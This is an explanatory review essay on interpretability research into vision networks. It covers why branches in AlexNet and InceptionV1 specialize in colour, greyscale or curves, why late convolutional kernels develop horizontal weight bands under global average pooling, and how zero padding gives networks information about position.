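*Branch Specialization* suggests that training creates a positive feedback loop between the successive layers of a branch. Suppose the 1×1 layer in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b happens to carry slightly more information about short curves than the 1×1 layer in the 3×3 branch. Curve detectors are then easier to build in the 5×5 layer. Once a few have formed, better information about curves would make them more useful, so gradient descent shifts the 1×1 weights to supply it, which makes more curve detectors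 easier to build in the 5×5 layer.

The article also argues that anyone dividing a network into pieces with limited communication between them would keep similar features together, because those features probably need to share more information. Both arguments are intuitions, and the article does not test them by following a network through training. Other researchers have studied simpler models in which equations describe the competition between branches.

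### A shared error and a local factor

Brokman and Gilboa analysed how training changes branches whose outputs are summed:

f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x)

Let w be a weight in branch k, and let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = (∂v_k/∂w) · (dL/df)

The first factor is local to branch k, and the second is shared by all branches. When the branches together give the right output for an image, the shared factor is zero, so no branch changes in response to that image, even one that contributed nothing to the output. When the output is wrong, each branch changes according to its local factor.

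Their smallest examples have one neuron per branch, v_k(x) = σ(w_k·x + b_k), where σ is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Suppose the constant is 0.01 and, for the input x = 1, w_k·x + b_k is positive for one neuron and negative for another. The local factor for w_k is x times the slope of σ, so it is 1 for the first neuron and 0.01 for the second. The first neuron's weight changes a hundred times as fast, so the second's has barely changed by the time the first has corrected the error.

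In one of these examples, the network had to output 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, and 0.5 at x = 0. Brokman and Gilboa trained it 1,000 times for each number of branches, and with ten or more, nearly every run succeeded. In the other, which had four different targets, adding branches hardly changed the number of active ones, so the extra branches stayed silent. (A branch counted as active if its response was at least 10% as large as the largest.)

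Brokman and Gilboa's 16-branch CIFAR-10 classifier also had silent branches. For the first layer of each branch, they measured how much a small change in one weight altered the gradient for another. By the end of training, a change in one weight altered almost only the gradients for weights in the same branch. This would be expected if each image engages few branches, because a branch with a local factor of zero does not react when the shared error changes. They conjecture that most local factors reach zero, but their argument relies on assumptions they list as open problems, including one about how many images the network fits perfectly.

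They also trained an image generator with nine branches, each of which outputs a picture. For animal faces, different branches contributed colour patterns, fur textures, whiskers and contours, or eyes and noses.

The factorization holds for any sum of branches, even one whose branches all share every task. It explains why a branch stops learning once the others have solved a problem, but not how one branch gets so far ahead of the others.

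### A race between linear pathways

A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no non-linearity between them. Its learning is more complicated than a single layer's, and its branches can compete. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) analyses linear branches, or "pathways", that receive the same input and have their outputs added together.

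They describe the task with a singular value decomposition, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Here the table records how inputs and outputs vary together. In their example, the inputs are eight objects and the outputs are 15 properties. One property belongs to all eight objects, two belong to four objects each, four to two each, and eight to one each. The strongest pattern represents what all the objects have in common, and the next represents the difference between the two halves of the set.

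Each pattern is a feature that the network has to learn. Under suitable starting conditions the patterns do not interfere with one another, so it is enough to follow the strength of one feature in each pathway. In the simplest version, a pathway has D layers and represents the feature with the same weight a in each, which gives it the strength u = a^D. If the target strength is S, the error is e = S − Σu, summed over the pathways. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes each weight at the rate

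da/dt = a^(D−1) · e

because a^(D−1) is the product of the other weights in the pathway. By the chain rule, du/dt = D · a^(D−1) · da/dt, so

du/dt = D · u^(2 − 2/D) · e

All the pathways share the error e, and the rest of each pathway's growth rate depends only on its own strength u and the depth D. Dividing by u gives the growth rate relative to current strength, D · u^(1 − 2/D) · e. With two layers, the exponent is zero, so all pathways grow by the same percentage and keep their starting ratio. With three or more, a stronger pathway grows by a higher percentage, so its relative lead widens until the error reaches zero. The table shows the final strengths of two pathways when the target is 1.

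| Layers (D) | Final strengths, starting at 0.02 and 0.01 | Final strengths, starting at 0.011 and 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.59 and 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.78 and 0.22 |

For D = 3, the growth equation keeps u₂^(−1/3) − u₁^(−1/3) constant. This difference is 0.96 for the first pair of starting strengths, so when u₁ + u₂ = 1, u₁ is 0.88 and u₂ is 0.12.

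Shi and colleagues start from random weights instead of equal ones, but depth has the same effect. In simulations with 1,000 units per layer, two pathways divided the features fairly evenly at depth D = 2 and less evenly at D = 3 or 4. At D = 7, each of the strongest features was mostly in one pathway. The trend was the same with ReLU or tanh after each layer. One pathway gets ahead on a feature because of random differences in the starting weights, so in an infinitely wide network, where those differences vanish, the pathways would share every feature equally.

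D is the number of layers of weights that belong to one pathway alone, including the weights applied to its output. At the start of AlexNet, each half has D = 3: the first layer, the second layer, and the third-layer weights applied to that half's output. The 3×3 and 5×5 branches of an Inception block also have D = 3, from the reduction, the larger convolution, and the next block's weights on the result. The race favours the leading pathway only when D is at least 3. The 1×1 and pooling branches have D = 2, so the race alone does not predict that they will specialize.

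Which pathway wins a feature depends on the random seed, and Shi and colleagues point out that different features do not generally prefer different pathways. The linear race can explain why a single feature concentrates in one pathway, but not why whole groups of related features gather in the same one, as they do in branch specialization. If ten colour features each went to one of two identical pathways at random, all ten would end up together in only one run out of 512. In AlexNet, most colour filters gathered on one card in every run, so something else must keep related features together.

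Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, found an effect that might do so. They studied linear networks with gates, which they set for each input to control which pathways were active. In one task, a signal could arrive at any of M inputs and had to reach any of M outputs, giving M² routes. A hidden layer shared by all routes learns from every training example, while a layer reserved for one route learns only from that route's examples. The shared layer therefore learns faster and removes most of the error before the reserved layers have learned much.

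In simulations with ten inputs and ten outputs, the networks reliably came to use shared layers once training covered about 40% of the routes. They could then also handle routes they had not been trained on. Saxe and colleagues got similar results with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, provided the starting weights were small. Curves, circles and spirals all need similar inputs, so a branch that supplies those inputs to several of these features might gain the same advantage. However, the experiments did not test features inside a classifier.

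### Starting weights and large steps

In the race, random starting weights pick the winner. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, show that they can also determine whether there is a winner at all. They treat two hidden neurons as two pathways and ask whether the faster one finishes learning before the slower one starts. For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight h, the imbalance λ = h² − ‖w‖² stays constant during training. With suitably scaled inputs, the speed of learning depends on

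k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the feature. If s is 1, a balanced neuron has k = 2, and a neuron with an imbalance of 3 has k = 3.6. A large imbalance in the faster neuron thus favours specialization, while a large imbalance in the slower one works against it.

Earlier research had suggested that the activation function determines whether a network specializes, with sigmoid-shaped functions leading to specialization and ReLU preventing it. Jarvis and colleagues obtained a specialized ReLU network and an unspecialized sigmoidal one by choosing the starting weights. Asymmetry among the outgoing weights had the strongest influence on specialization. Their theory assumes random, normally distributed inputs, which they acknowledge are very different from real data.

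Interrupting one pathway early in training can also change which pathway dominates. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, temporarily stopped one of two pathways from learning. An early interruption let the other pathway learn a larger share of each feature, especially in deeper networks, while a late one had almost no effect. In a four-layer simulation, an interruption in the middle of training affected only the features not yet learned. The two pathways equally shared the features learned before the interruption, so having four layers does not guarantee that one pathway will dominate.

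Most of this theory assumes that training moves in very small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that large steps can push the pathways back towards sharing. In the simple model above, a step of size η changes the strength of each pathway by about η · D · u^(2 − 2/D) · e. The new error is therefore approximately

(1 − ηλ) · e, with λ = Σ D · u^(2 − 2/D)

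In this equation λ is the sharpness, which measures the curvature of the loss and is unrelated to the imbalance of a neuron. If ηλ is greater than 2, the error changes sign and grows at every step. The table gives the result for two three-layer pathways with a target of 1 and a step size of 0.8.

| Division of the feature | Sharpness | Error multiplied at each step by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3.00 | −1.40 |
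| 0.88 and 0.12 | 2.70 | −1.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.38 | −0.90 |

Only the equal division is stable. In Kim and Lee's simulations, one pathway first becomes stronger than the other, as the small-step theory predicts. The error then starts alternating between positive and negative, which gradually transfers strength to the weaker pathway until the sharpness falls to 2/η. A small two-pathway network with tanh behaved the same way. Kim and Lee prove that this transfer occurs near the balanced solution, but not that every training run reaches that region.

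These results may not all carry over to image classifiers. Kim and Lee argue that large steps are typical of practical training, yet AlexNet and InceptionV1 developed specialized branches in ordinary training. A shortage of channels may explain this. Two linear pathways with 1,000 units each can both represent a handful of features with units to spare, but a classifier that split each curve detector between two branches would use up channels in both. The effects most likely to carry over are those that also appear in small ReLU and tanh networks, such as stronger concentration with depth and sensitivity to events early in training.

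### A division that may exist without branches

*Branch Specialization* reports that AlexNet's split between greyscale and colour also appears when researchers divide the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they train those networks on the Places photographs instead of ImageNet. Branches that specialize in curves also seem to be common, but that evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers had carefully studied only one such branch, the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

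"Branch Specialization" proposes that branches reveal a division that would exist without them. Networks without branches also learn colour detectors and greyscale Gabor filters in their first layer. If the next layer mostly combines colour with colour and greyscale with greyscale, the channels already form two loosely connected groups. A network with two branches can then put one group in each and lose little.

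To test this, the researchers examined networks whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. In InceptionV1 the second convolution is 1×1, so the weights between those layers form a 64×64 matrix. They took the absolute value of each weight, which measures how strongly two channels are connected regardless of whether the connection excites or inhibits, and then applied a singular value decomposition. The strongest pattern separated colour channels from greyscale ones. The second seemed to arrange channels by frequency, or how fine a detail they respond to. The researchers found this both in an InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet and in one trained on Places365.

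This is weaker evidence of two groups than it appears. The strongest pattern in a table with no negative numbers can also be written without them, so it cannot give colour and greyscale opposite signs, only larger values to one of them. The table below shows two invented networks, each with one colour and one greyscale channel in both layers.

| Weight (absolute value) | Two groups | No groups, stronger colour channels |
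|---|---|---|
| Colour to colour | 3 | 4 |
| Colour to greyscale | 1 | 2 |
| Greyscale to colour | 1 | 2 |
| Greyscale to greyscale | 3 | 1 |
| Strongest pattern (colour, greyscale) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.89, 0.45) |

The first network has a real division between the two kinds of channel, but it appears only in the second pattern, (0.71, −0.71). The strongest pattern treats both kinds alike. In the other network, every weight is the product of two channels' overall strengths, so there are no groups, but the strongest pattern still separates colour from greyscale. The published result could therefore reflect either a division or a difference in overall strength. (The article's credits refer to "weight PCA experiments", and principal component analysis usually subtracts averages first, which would allow both signs.) Comparing the weights with a shuffled version would help to tell the two explanations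 apart, but the article does not do this.

The second pattern suggested that a network with more than two branches should divide its features by frequency as well as colour. The researchers trained a small ImageNet classifier with four branches in the first layer and roughly the InceptionV1 architecture after that. One branch learned high-frequency greyscale features, another learned mid-frequency features that were mostly greyscale, the third mid-frequency colour, and the fourth low-frequency colour.

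This supports the explanation, because the prediction came from layers without branches. But the evidence comes from one network, and the researchers described its branches by eye. None of the four branches specialized in high-frequency colour or low-frequency greyscale. The branches look like steps along a single scale from fine greyscale to coarse colour, so they do not show that colour and frequency are separate divisions.

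If the explanation is right, the division recurs because networks trained on photographs learn similar features with similar connections. Which branch gets which group can still be random, as it is for AlexNet's two GPUs. The explanation does not account for why colour and greyscale features connect separately, and the decomposition covers only the first two layers. It is unknown whether unbranched networks also have a separate group of curve features in deeper layers.

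### When the branches differ

If one branch suits a feature better than the others do, which branch learns that feature may not be random. In *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, Li and Deza (2021) trained small networks with one convolutional branch and one fully connected branch to report the stripe angle and average colour of Gabor patches. They expected the convolutional branch to suit the angle task and the fully connected branch to suit the colour task.

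The tasks divided this way in all ten runs. A second experiment used two identical convolutional branches, and the tasks were to report the pattern's angle and size. To see what each branch did, Li and Deza silenced one or both and measured the mean squared error. The table gives the results for the angle task.

| Branches and training | Both branches | One branch alone | Other branch alone | Neither |
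|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different, both tasks at once | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Identical, both tasks at once | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.338 |
| Identical, tasks alternating every epoch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Identical, tasks alternating every 10 epochs | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. In the first row, the fully connected branch contributes nothing to the angle task, since the error without the convolutional branch is the same as with neither branch. Identical branches also specialized, though not always completely. Giving one task more weight in training made little difference to either result.

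Alternating the tasks every ten epochs made both branches contribute to both tasks. Li and Deza suggest that the training schedule can therefore control specialization. However, these networks were much worse at the angle task, with an error of 0.084 instead of 0.007, so their weaker specialization may partly reflect incomplete learning.

These results suggest that kernel size and competition could both contribute to branch specialization in InceptionV1. A 5×5 kernel might determine which branch gets the curve detectors, and competition might keep them from spreading to the others. The comparison is loose, because two tasks with separate outputs are much easier to divide than the hundreds of related features in one layer of a classifier.

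Separate tasks do not guarantee specialization either. In Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, specialization emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable. If the same is true of image classifiers, their features must fall into groups that can work fairly independently.

### Looking for groups in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, searched whole networks for such groups without deciding in advance what they should contain. They treated each channel as a point in a graph and connected channels in neighbouring layers. The strength of a connection is the sum of the absolute values in the kernel between the two channels. An algorithm then divided the channels into 12 groups, and a score called the n-cut measured how much the groups connect to one another:

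n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of connections between group i and all the others, and vol(X_i) is the sum of the connection strengths of every channel in the group. A low score means the groups are well separated. Of the two invented networks above, the one with two groups scores 0.5. The other scores 1, which is the score for two groups that connect without preference. The n-cut therefore distinguishes these two cases, which the strongest singular pattern may not distinguish.

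With 12 groups of equal size, the score is 11 when there is no preference. The small convolutional networks that Filan and colleagues tested scored about 10.9 before training, and most scored lower afterwards. But a few large weights can lower the score by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and scored the shuffled networks.

Six ImageNet classifiers, including Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, reliably had lower scores than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Inception-V3 also had a low score in absolute terms, probably because of its branches. VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 mostly did no better than their shuffled versions. The exceptions were networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and then pruned, which removes small weights.

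*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, found that only one of ten CIFAR-10 networks was more modular than all 320 of its shuffled versions, and it describes trained networks as still "rather monolithic". Unbranched networks therefore have some group structure, but it is usually faint and depends on the data and the training method.

The structure of the task also affected how clusterable the networks became. Filan and colleagues gave some networks two small pictures at once, in separate input channels. The networks became somewhat more clusterable when the correct answer depended on the sum of two unrelated labels than when both pictures belonged to the same class. In the first case, part of the network can process each picture independently before combining the results.

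The n-cut uses only the weights, so a group with a good score need not correspond to colour, curves or any other type of feature. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examines what such groups do by setting all the weights into and out of a group to zero, measuring how much accuracy falls overall and for each class, and comparing the result with that for random groups. The same test on the colour and greyscale channels of an unbranched network could show whether the proposed division matters to the network's output.

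### Comparison with brain areas

The split between colour and greyscale resembles one in the primate brain, where visual area V2 contains two kinds of stripes. One kind is sensitive to orientation or brightness, and the other contains neurons selective for colour. *Branch Specialization* makes this comparison cautiously because its authors had no expertise in neuroscience.

In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes wrote that they were struck that specialization emerged without complex rules for each branch. Many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. If brains work like these networks, the mechanisms that separate the pathways may be the critical ones. Nolan and Hawes also stressed that brains and artificial networks differ. For example, there is good evidence that the brain fine-tunes the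 activation functions of neurons in different circuits, and they wondered whether tuning each branch in a similar way would improve artificial networks.

Experiments on vision in kittens allow a more direct comparison with the pathway race. Covering one eye early in life causes permanent loss of vision in that eye. But if part of the retina in the open eye is damaged, the kitten still learns to use the limited information from the covered eye. Kleinman and colleagues imitated this by stopping one pathway from learning for the first 200 epochs and permanently removing one feature from the other. Once the first pathway could learn again, it learned only the feature that the other lacked. Competition can therefore produce this pattern by itself, although the most widely accepted explanation for such early learning periods in animals is chemical changes that make the ageing brain less adaptable.

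## Weight banding and the loss of position in pooling

Branches influence where features form, and a network's final layers also seem to influence the weights before them. Networks that average away position before classifying an image tend to develop horizontal stripes in their last convolutional kernels. Ludwig Schubert, who co-wrote *Weight Banding*, noticed the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug.

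### Making the stripes visible

A unit in the last 3×3 layer of ResNet50 has nine kernel positions and 512 input channels, which makes 4,608 incoming weights. A colour picture can show only three numbers at each position, one each for red, green and blue. *Visualizing Weights* therefore recommends reducing the input channels to three combinations with non-negative matrix factorization:

W(u, v, k) ≈ S₁(u, v) · C₁(k) + S₂(u, v) · C₂(k) + S₃(u, v) · C₃(k)

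Each list C describes a mixture of input channels, and the matching map S shows how much weight the unit gives that mixture at each position of the kernel. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorization allows no negative numbers, but weights can be negative, so the method here is one-sided and requires only one of the two sets of factors to be non-negative. The three maps become the red, green and blue parts of a small picture.

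Suppose that a 3×3 kernel looks for sky in its top row, trees in its middle row and grass in its bottom row. The three mixtures are then the sky, tree and grass channels, each map is non-zero in a single row, and the picture has a red, a green and a blue stripe. In a perfectly banded kernel, the weights depend on the vertical offset v but not on the horizontal offset u, so W(u, v, k) = w(v, k) and

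out(x, y) = b + Σ_k Σ_v w(v, k) · [ Σ_u in_k(x + u, y + v) ]

The inner sum adds up each row of the window before the vertical weights apply, so the output can change when an object moves up or down within the window but not when it moves sideways. Real kernels come close to this pattern, though some have slightly more weight in the centre of the middle stripe.

Which factor becomes red is arbitrary, so Petrov and colleagues used a rule of thumb to keep the colours consistent across units. They also sorted the units by similarity, which makes it easy to see when a whole layer follows one pattern.

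The pictures show how a unit arranges its inputs, but not what those inputs detect. A red stripe above a blue one could mean sky above grass, a head above a body, or something with no simple name. Using three factors may also make a gradual change from top to bottom look like three separate bands. But the method does not create the bands' horizontal direction. When *Visualizing Weights* applied it to two 5×5 branches, the kernels had varied spatial patterns in mixed4d and stripes in mixed5b.

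### Where the stripes appear

Petrov and colleagues found stripes in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet. They attribute the difference to the networks' final stages. AlexNet has no global average pooling, and its last feature maps go into a fully connected layer whose weights vary strongly with vertical position. This variation is good evidence that vertical position helps to classify photographs, at least when the classifier has access to it.

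Comparing four networks that differ in depth, kernel size and training cannot show which difference matters, so Petrov and colleagues built a simpler network that they could change one part at a time.

### Experiments on a simplified network

The simplified network has six groups of convolutions. L2 pooling layers between the groups combine the values in each window through their squares instead of taking the largest. Global average pooling then reduces the final 7×7 maps to 512 numbers, and one fully connected layer turns these into 1,001 outputs. Petrov and colleagues trained the network on the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for 90 epochs. It reliably developed stripes in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually in the two layers before it.

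In one training run, rotating every image by 90° made the stripes vertical. As with the mirrored training run described earlier, if nothing in the code distinguishes rows from columns, rotating both the images and the starting weights must rotate the final network too. A bug that always favoured rows would have produced horizontal stripes again. The direction of the stripes therefore comes from the photographs, in which up and down differ much more than left and right.

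The other main experiments changed the pooling at the end of the network.

| What reaches the classifier | Weights in the classifier | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| One average per channel | 512 × 1,001 ≈ 0.5 million | In 5b, and usually in the two layers before it |
| One average per row of each channel | 7 × 512 × 1,001 ≈ 3.6 million | In 5a but not in 5b |
| All 49 positions of each channel | 49 × 512 × 1,001 ≈ 25 million | None |

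The network without pooling overfit, meaning it learned its training images too closely and did worse on new ones. Petrov and colleagues still took the disappearance of the stripes as "pretty strong evidence" that heavy pooling after the last convolutions causes banding.

A network that averages only along the rows keeps vertical position and discards horizontal position. If the stripes exist to preserve vertical position through pooling, this network should not develop them. Petrov and colleagues were surprised to find that its second-to-last layer, 5a, had clear stripes much like those in 5b of the original network, although the stripes had at first seemed to be gone.

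They also tried several other modifications, and the stripes persisted in all of them. Few changes therefore affect the banding that training this network produces.

To check the results in standard architectures, InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 were each trained from scratch in three versions, one unchanged, one with rotated images, and one without the pooling before the fully connected layers. Rotating the images changed the direction of the stripes in all three networks. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19's weights remained much like those of its unchanged version.

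### How stripes could preserve vertical order

Petrov and colleagues propose that banding is a learned way to preserve spatial information before pooling discards it. To see how pooling loses position, suppose an image has a single column of four positions, which contain sky, sky, grass and grass from top to bottom. One channel is 1 wherever there is sky and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for grass. Averaging gives 0.5 for each channel. If the column is turned upside down, the averages are still 0.5, so a classifier that receives only these averages cannot tell the two images apart.

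We can add a filter for "sky above, grass below" before the averaging. Its kernel is three positions high, with a weight of +1 for sky at the top and +1 for grass at the bottom. The bias is −1, and a ReLU follows. Positions beyond the ends of the column count as zero.

| Position | First column | Filter output | Reversed column | Filter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | sky | 0 | grass | 0 |
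| 2 | sky | 1 | grass | 0 |
| 3 | grass | 1 | sky | 0 |
| 4 (bottom) | grass | 0 | sky | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | | 0 |

At position 2, for example, sky is above and grass is below, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At most other positions, only one condition or neither holds, so the ReLU outputs zero. The filter's average output therefore differs between the two columns, even though the averages of its inputs do not. The filter converts a spatial arrangement into channel activity, which pooling preserves.

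This requires the ReLU. Away from the borders, the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so the classifier could compute a purely linear filter's average output from the two original averages.

The filter detects relative position, because it responds to sky above grass wherever the boundary lies. The stripes also encode relative position. In InceptionV1's last block, a 5×5 kernel covers five of the feature map's seven rows, so it can compare distant parts of the photograph.

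The hypothesis also has to explain why the stripes don't encode horizontal order. Photographs as a group are nearly mirror-symmetric, so whether a tree is to the left or right of a house seldom affects the label. The kernel constraint for flips allows kernels that are their own mirror images, as banded kernels are, but it also allows mirrored pairs that use horizontal order, like those behind InceptionV1's left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Mirror symmetry is therefore compatible with stripes but does not require them. Perhaps by the last layer the network has already detected the objects for which left and right matter, and only the rough layout of the scene remains, though nobody seems to have tested this.

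### How strong the causal evidence is

VGG19 is a more serious problem for the hypothesis than a single exception might seem, because in its standard form it has no global average pooling. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) notes that all its pooling layers take the maximum over 2×2 windows, and *Wise-SrNet* (2021) describes global average pooling as the usual ending of classifiers designed after VGG. The last pooling layer of VGG19 outputs 512 maps of 7×7 positions, and all 25,088 values go into a fully connected layer.

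VGG19 can develop stripes without global average pooling. *Weight Banding* describes the layer removed from VGG19 as global average pooling, but the standard network has no such layer, and the paper doesn't mention adding one. If the network was standard, its stripes formed even though the classifier could already treat all 49 positions differently. If the researchers had added global average pooling, removing it should have eliminated the stripes, but they remained.

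AlexNet complicates the comparison further. Like standard VGG19, it has a max-pooling layer after its last convolution, but only VGG19 has stripes. A broader hypothesis, that stripes depend on the amount of pooling throughout the network, might explain both cases. Each 2×2 max-pooling layer discards the position of the largest value within its window, and VGG19 has five such layers, while AlexNet has only three pooling layers in total. Testing this hypothesis would require a different experiment that varies the amount of pooling throughout the network.

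In the simplified network, the number of weights is a confounding factor. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling partly because it has no weights to train and so cannot overfit, and partly because it sums out spatial information. Removing the layer therefore adds weights to the classifier as well as preserving spatial information. Ranking the three versions in the table by how much position information reaches the classifier gives the same order as ranking them by classifier size. The larger classifier may have changed what the convolutional layers needed to learn, or stopped them from learning as much once the network no longer made errors on the training images.

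A control could separate the two explanations by keeping global average pooling and enlarging the classifier in another way. For example, a hidden layer of about 16,600 units between the 512 averages and the 1,001 outputs would give the classifier about 25 million weights. If the stripes remained, the number of weights alone could not explain why they disappeared without global average pooling.

The result for row averaging is also difficult to fit into the hypothesis. A linear classifier that receives a separate average for each row can add up evidence for sky in row 1 and grass in row 6, but it cannot detect sky directly above grass at an arbitrary height. Stripes in an earlier layer would still be useful for that, which may explain the result. But a linear classifier that receives all 49 positions has the same limitation, and that network had no stripes, so the explanation would have to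 add something about horizontal position or overfitting.

In the simplified network, InceptionV1 and ResNet50, the ending of the network influences whether the last layer has stripes, and the photographs determine their direction. The experiments do not establish a general law about pooling. The purpose of the stripes is inferred from their shape, which is plausible but would be more convincing with a test that removes the stripes, leaves the rest of the network alone and measures what the network can no longer do. Petrov and colleagues do not report such a test, and they call it unclear whether banding is good or bad. The stripes may carry useful information, but the channels might do more if information about position could reach the classifier by a more efficient route.

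How much the loss of position matters is also uncertain. *Wise-SrNet* argues that global average pooling lowers accuracy by removing information, and that the problem grows with the size of the feature map, since the layer averages 49 values per channel for a 7×7 map and 256 for a 16×16 map. But Szegedy and colleagues found InceptionV1 slightly more accurate with average pooling than with fully connected layers, so other benefits of pooling made up for any harm from losing position.

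No replication of the banding experiments appears to have been published by December 2026, so the evidence still consists of the original article. Later research has examined other ways for a convolutional network to keep track of position.

### Position from the edge of the image

The argument for the ReLU in the sky and grass example ignored the borders. Without a ReLU, the filter's outputs are (−1, 1, 1, −1) for the first column and (0, −1, −1, 0) for the reversed one, with averages of 0 and −0.5. If the column wrapped around, with the bottom position treated as the one above the top, both averages would be 0. The difference comes entirely from the zeros beyond the ends of the column. Zero padding makes the filter's outputs depend on what lies at the very top and bottom, and some of that information survives the averaging.

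Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured how much information about position trained networks contain. They froze the weights of VGG16 and ResNet-152, both trained on ImageNet, and trained a single 3×3 convolution, with no padding of its own, on the networks' features. Its task was to produce a map that rises steadily from one side to the other, whatever the image shows. They scored the results on photographs by the rank correlation between the predicted and correct maps, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

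| Input to the added convolution | Left to right | Top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Features of VGG16 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Features of ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The features also gave high scores for completely black images, which contain no sky or ground to indicate position. When the researchers removed the padding from VGG16 without retraining it, the left-to-right score fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Padding the added convolution with one border of zeros raised its score on the image itself from 0.01 to 0.27. A follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), *Position, Padding and Predictions*, concludes that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding precludes it. The score of 0.38 without padding suggests that "precludes" is too strong for a network trained with padding.

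Position information becomes stronger with depth. In VGG16, the left-to-right score was 0.10 for features from the first block alone and 0.66 for features from the fifth. This is consistent with the information coming from the border, because each 3×3 layer carries it one position further inward. On a 7×7 map, four such layers are enough for the padding to affect the middle.

Some filters specialize in detecting the border. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) compared each filter's activations along the four edges of the map with its activations in the centre. They counted a filter as padding-aware if its response at an edge stood out even against the most extreme responses in the centre. About 2% of the filters met this threshold in ResNet-50, 2.7% in MobileNetV3 and 1.7% in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). A slightly looser threshold raised the number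 in ResNet-50 from 81 to 193. When the researchers replaced the zero padding with a reflection of the map, the filters they had examined closely stopped detecting the border.

About three-quarters of the padding-aware filters responded to only one edge, so they can distinguish top from bottom. In GoogLeNet, the method found no padding-aware filters in the last block, where the stripes are. In the block before that, it found 15 among the 448 filters with kernels larger than 1×1. The method is less reliable on small feature maps, so it may have missed some. If the count is roughly right, the banded layer does not get its vertical information by detecting the border directly, though earlier layers could pass some on.

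Padding can also produce another kind of stripe. Alsallakh and colleagues fed a traffic-light detector an all-zero image and averaged the activation maps in each layer. In the second layer, the average map was constant except for a border one position wide. In later layers, the disturbance grew thicker and spread inward as lines. One of these lines created a blind spot near the top of the image, where the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of 7%. Moving the scene slightly up or down made the light detectable again.

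These lines are in the activations, while weight banding is in the kernels. In the rotation experiment, the stripes in the weights turned with the photographs, but the zero padding stayed the same. Padding therefore cannot determine the direction of the stripes, although it might help them form.

Padding does leave its own visible trace in the weights. With images 224 pixels wide, every stride-2 layer of a ResNet uses the padding at the top and left of its map but not at the bottom and right. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged all the kernels in each layer and found that some averages near the stride-2 layers were clearly lopsided. Training with images 225 pixels wide, which makes the padding even, strongly reduced the asymmetry. It also raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%, with similar gains in four other networks. As with banding, an architectural choice changed the average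 shape of the weights across a layer, but here the researchers could trace the mechanism and measure its effect on accuracy.

### Position that survives pooling

A channel that responds only to objects in the upper left has a high average when an object is there and a low one otherwise. Global average pooling discards each channel's spatial map but keeps the channels separate, so a set of such channels can still encode where the object was. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested whether networks can use this. They placed a small CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to predict which cell it was in. The network had no fully connected layer. Its last convolution had one channel per cell, and the prediction was the cell whose channel had the highest average.

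This network was right every time. A second network had a fully connected layer after the pooling, but the researchers shuffled the channels before that layer. The table gives the results with zero padding and the shuffled network's accuracy when its task was to name the object instead.

| Grid | Location, normal order | Location, shuffled | Object, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100% | 78.8% | 73.6% |
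| 5×5 | 100% | 37.8% | 72.2% |
| 7×7 | 100% | 21.4% | 69.9% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that position depends on the order of the channels, while object identity mostly does not. The result for position is convincing, but the contrast with object identity is less so. The shuffled network did slightly better on location with the nine cells of the 3×3 grid than on classification with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its location accuracy fell only when the number of possible locations rose to 25 and then 49, and its classification accuracy might also have fallen with 49 classes.

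The researchers also tested an ordinary classifier, because a network trained to report location may learn position information that classifiers do not. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only a small layer to predict the location from its features. This layer also recovered the location, and shuffling again prevented it. Ordinary classification training therefore leaves position information that can pass through the pooling, though the experiment does not show that the classifier uses it.

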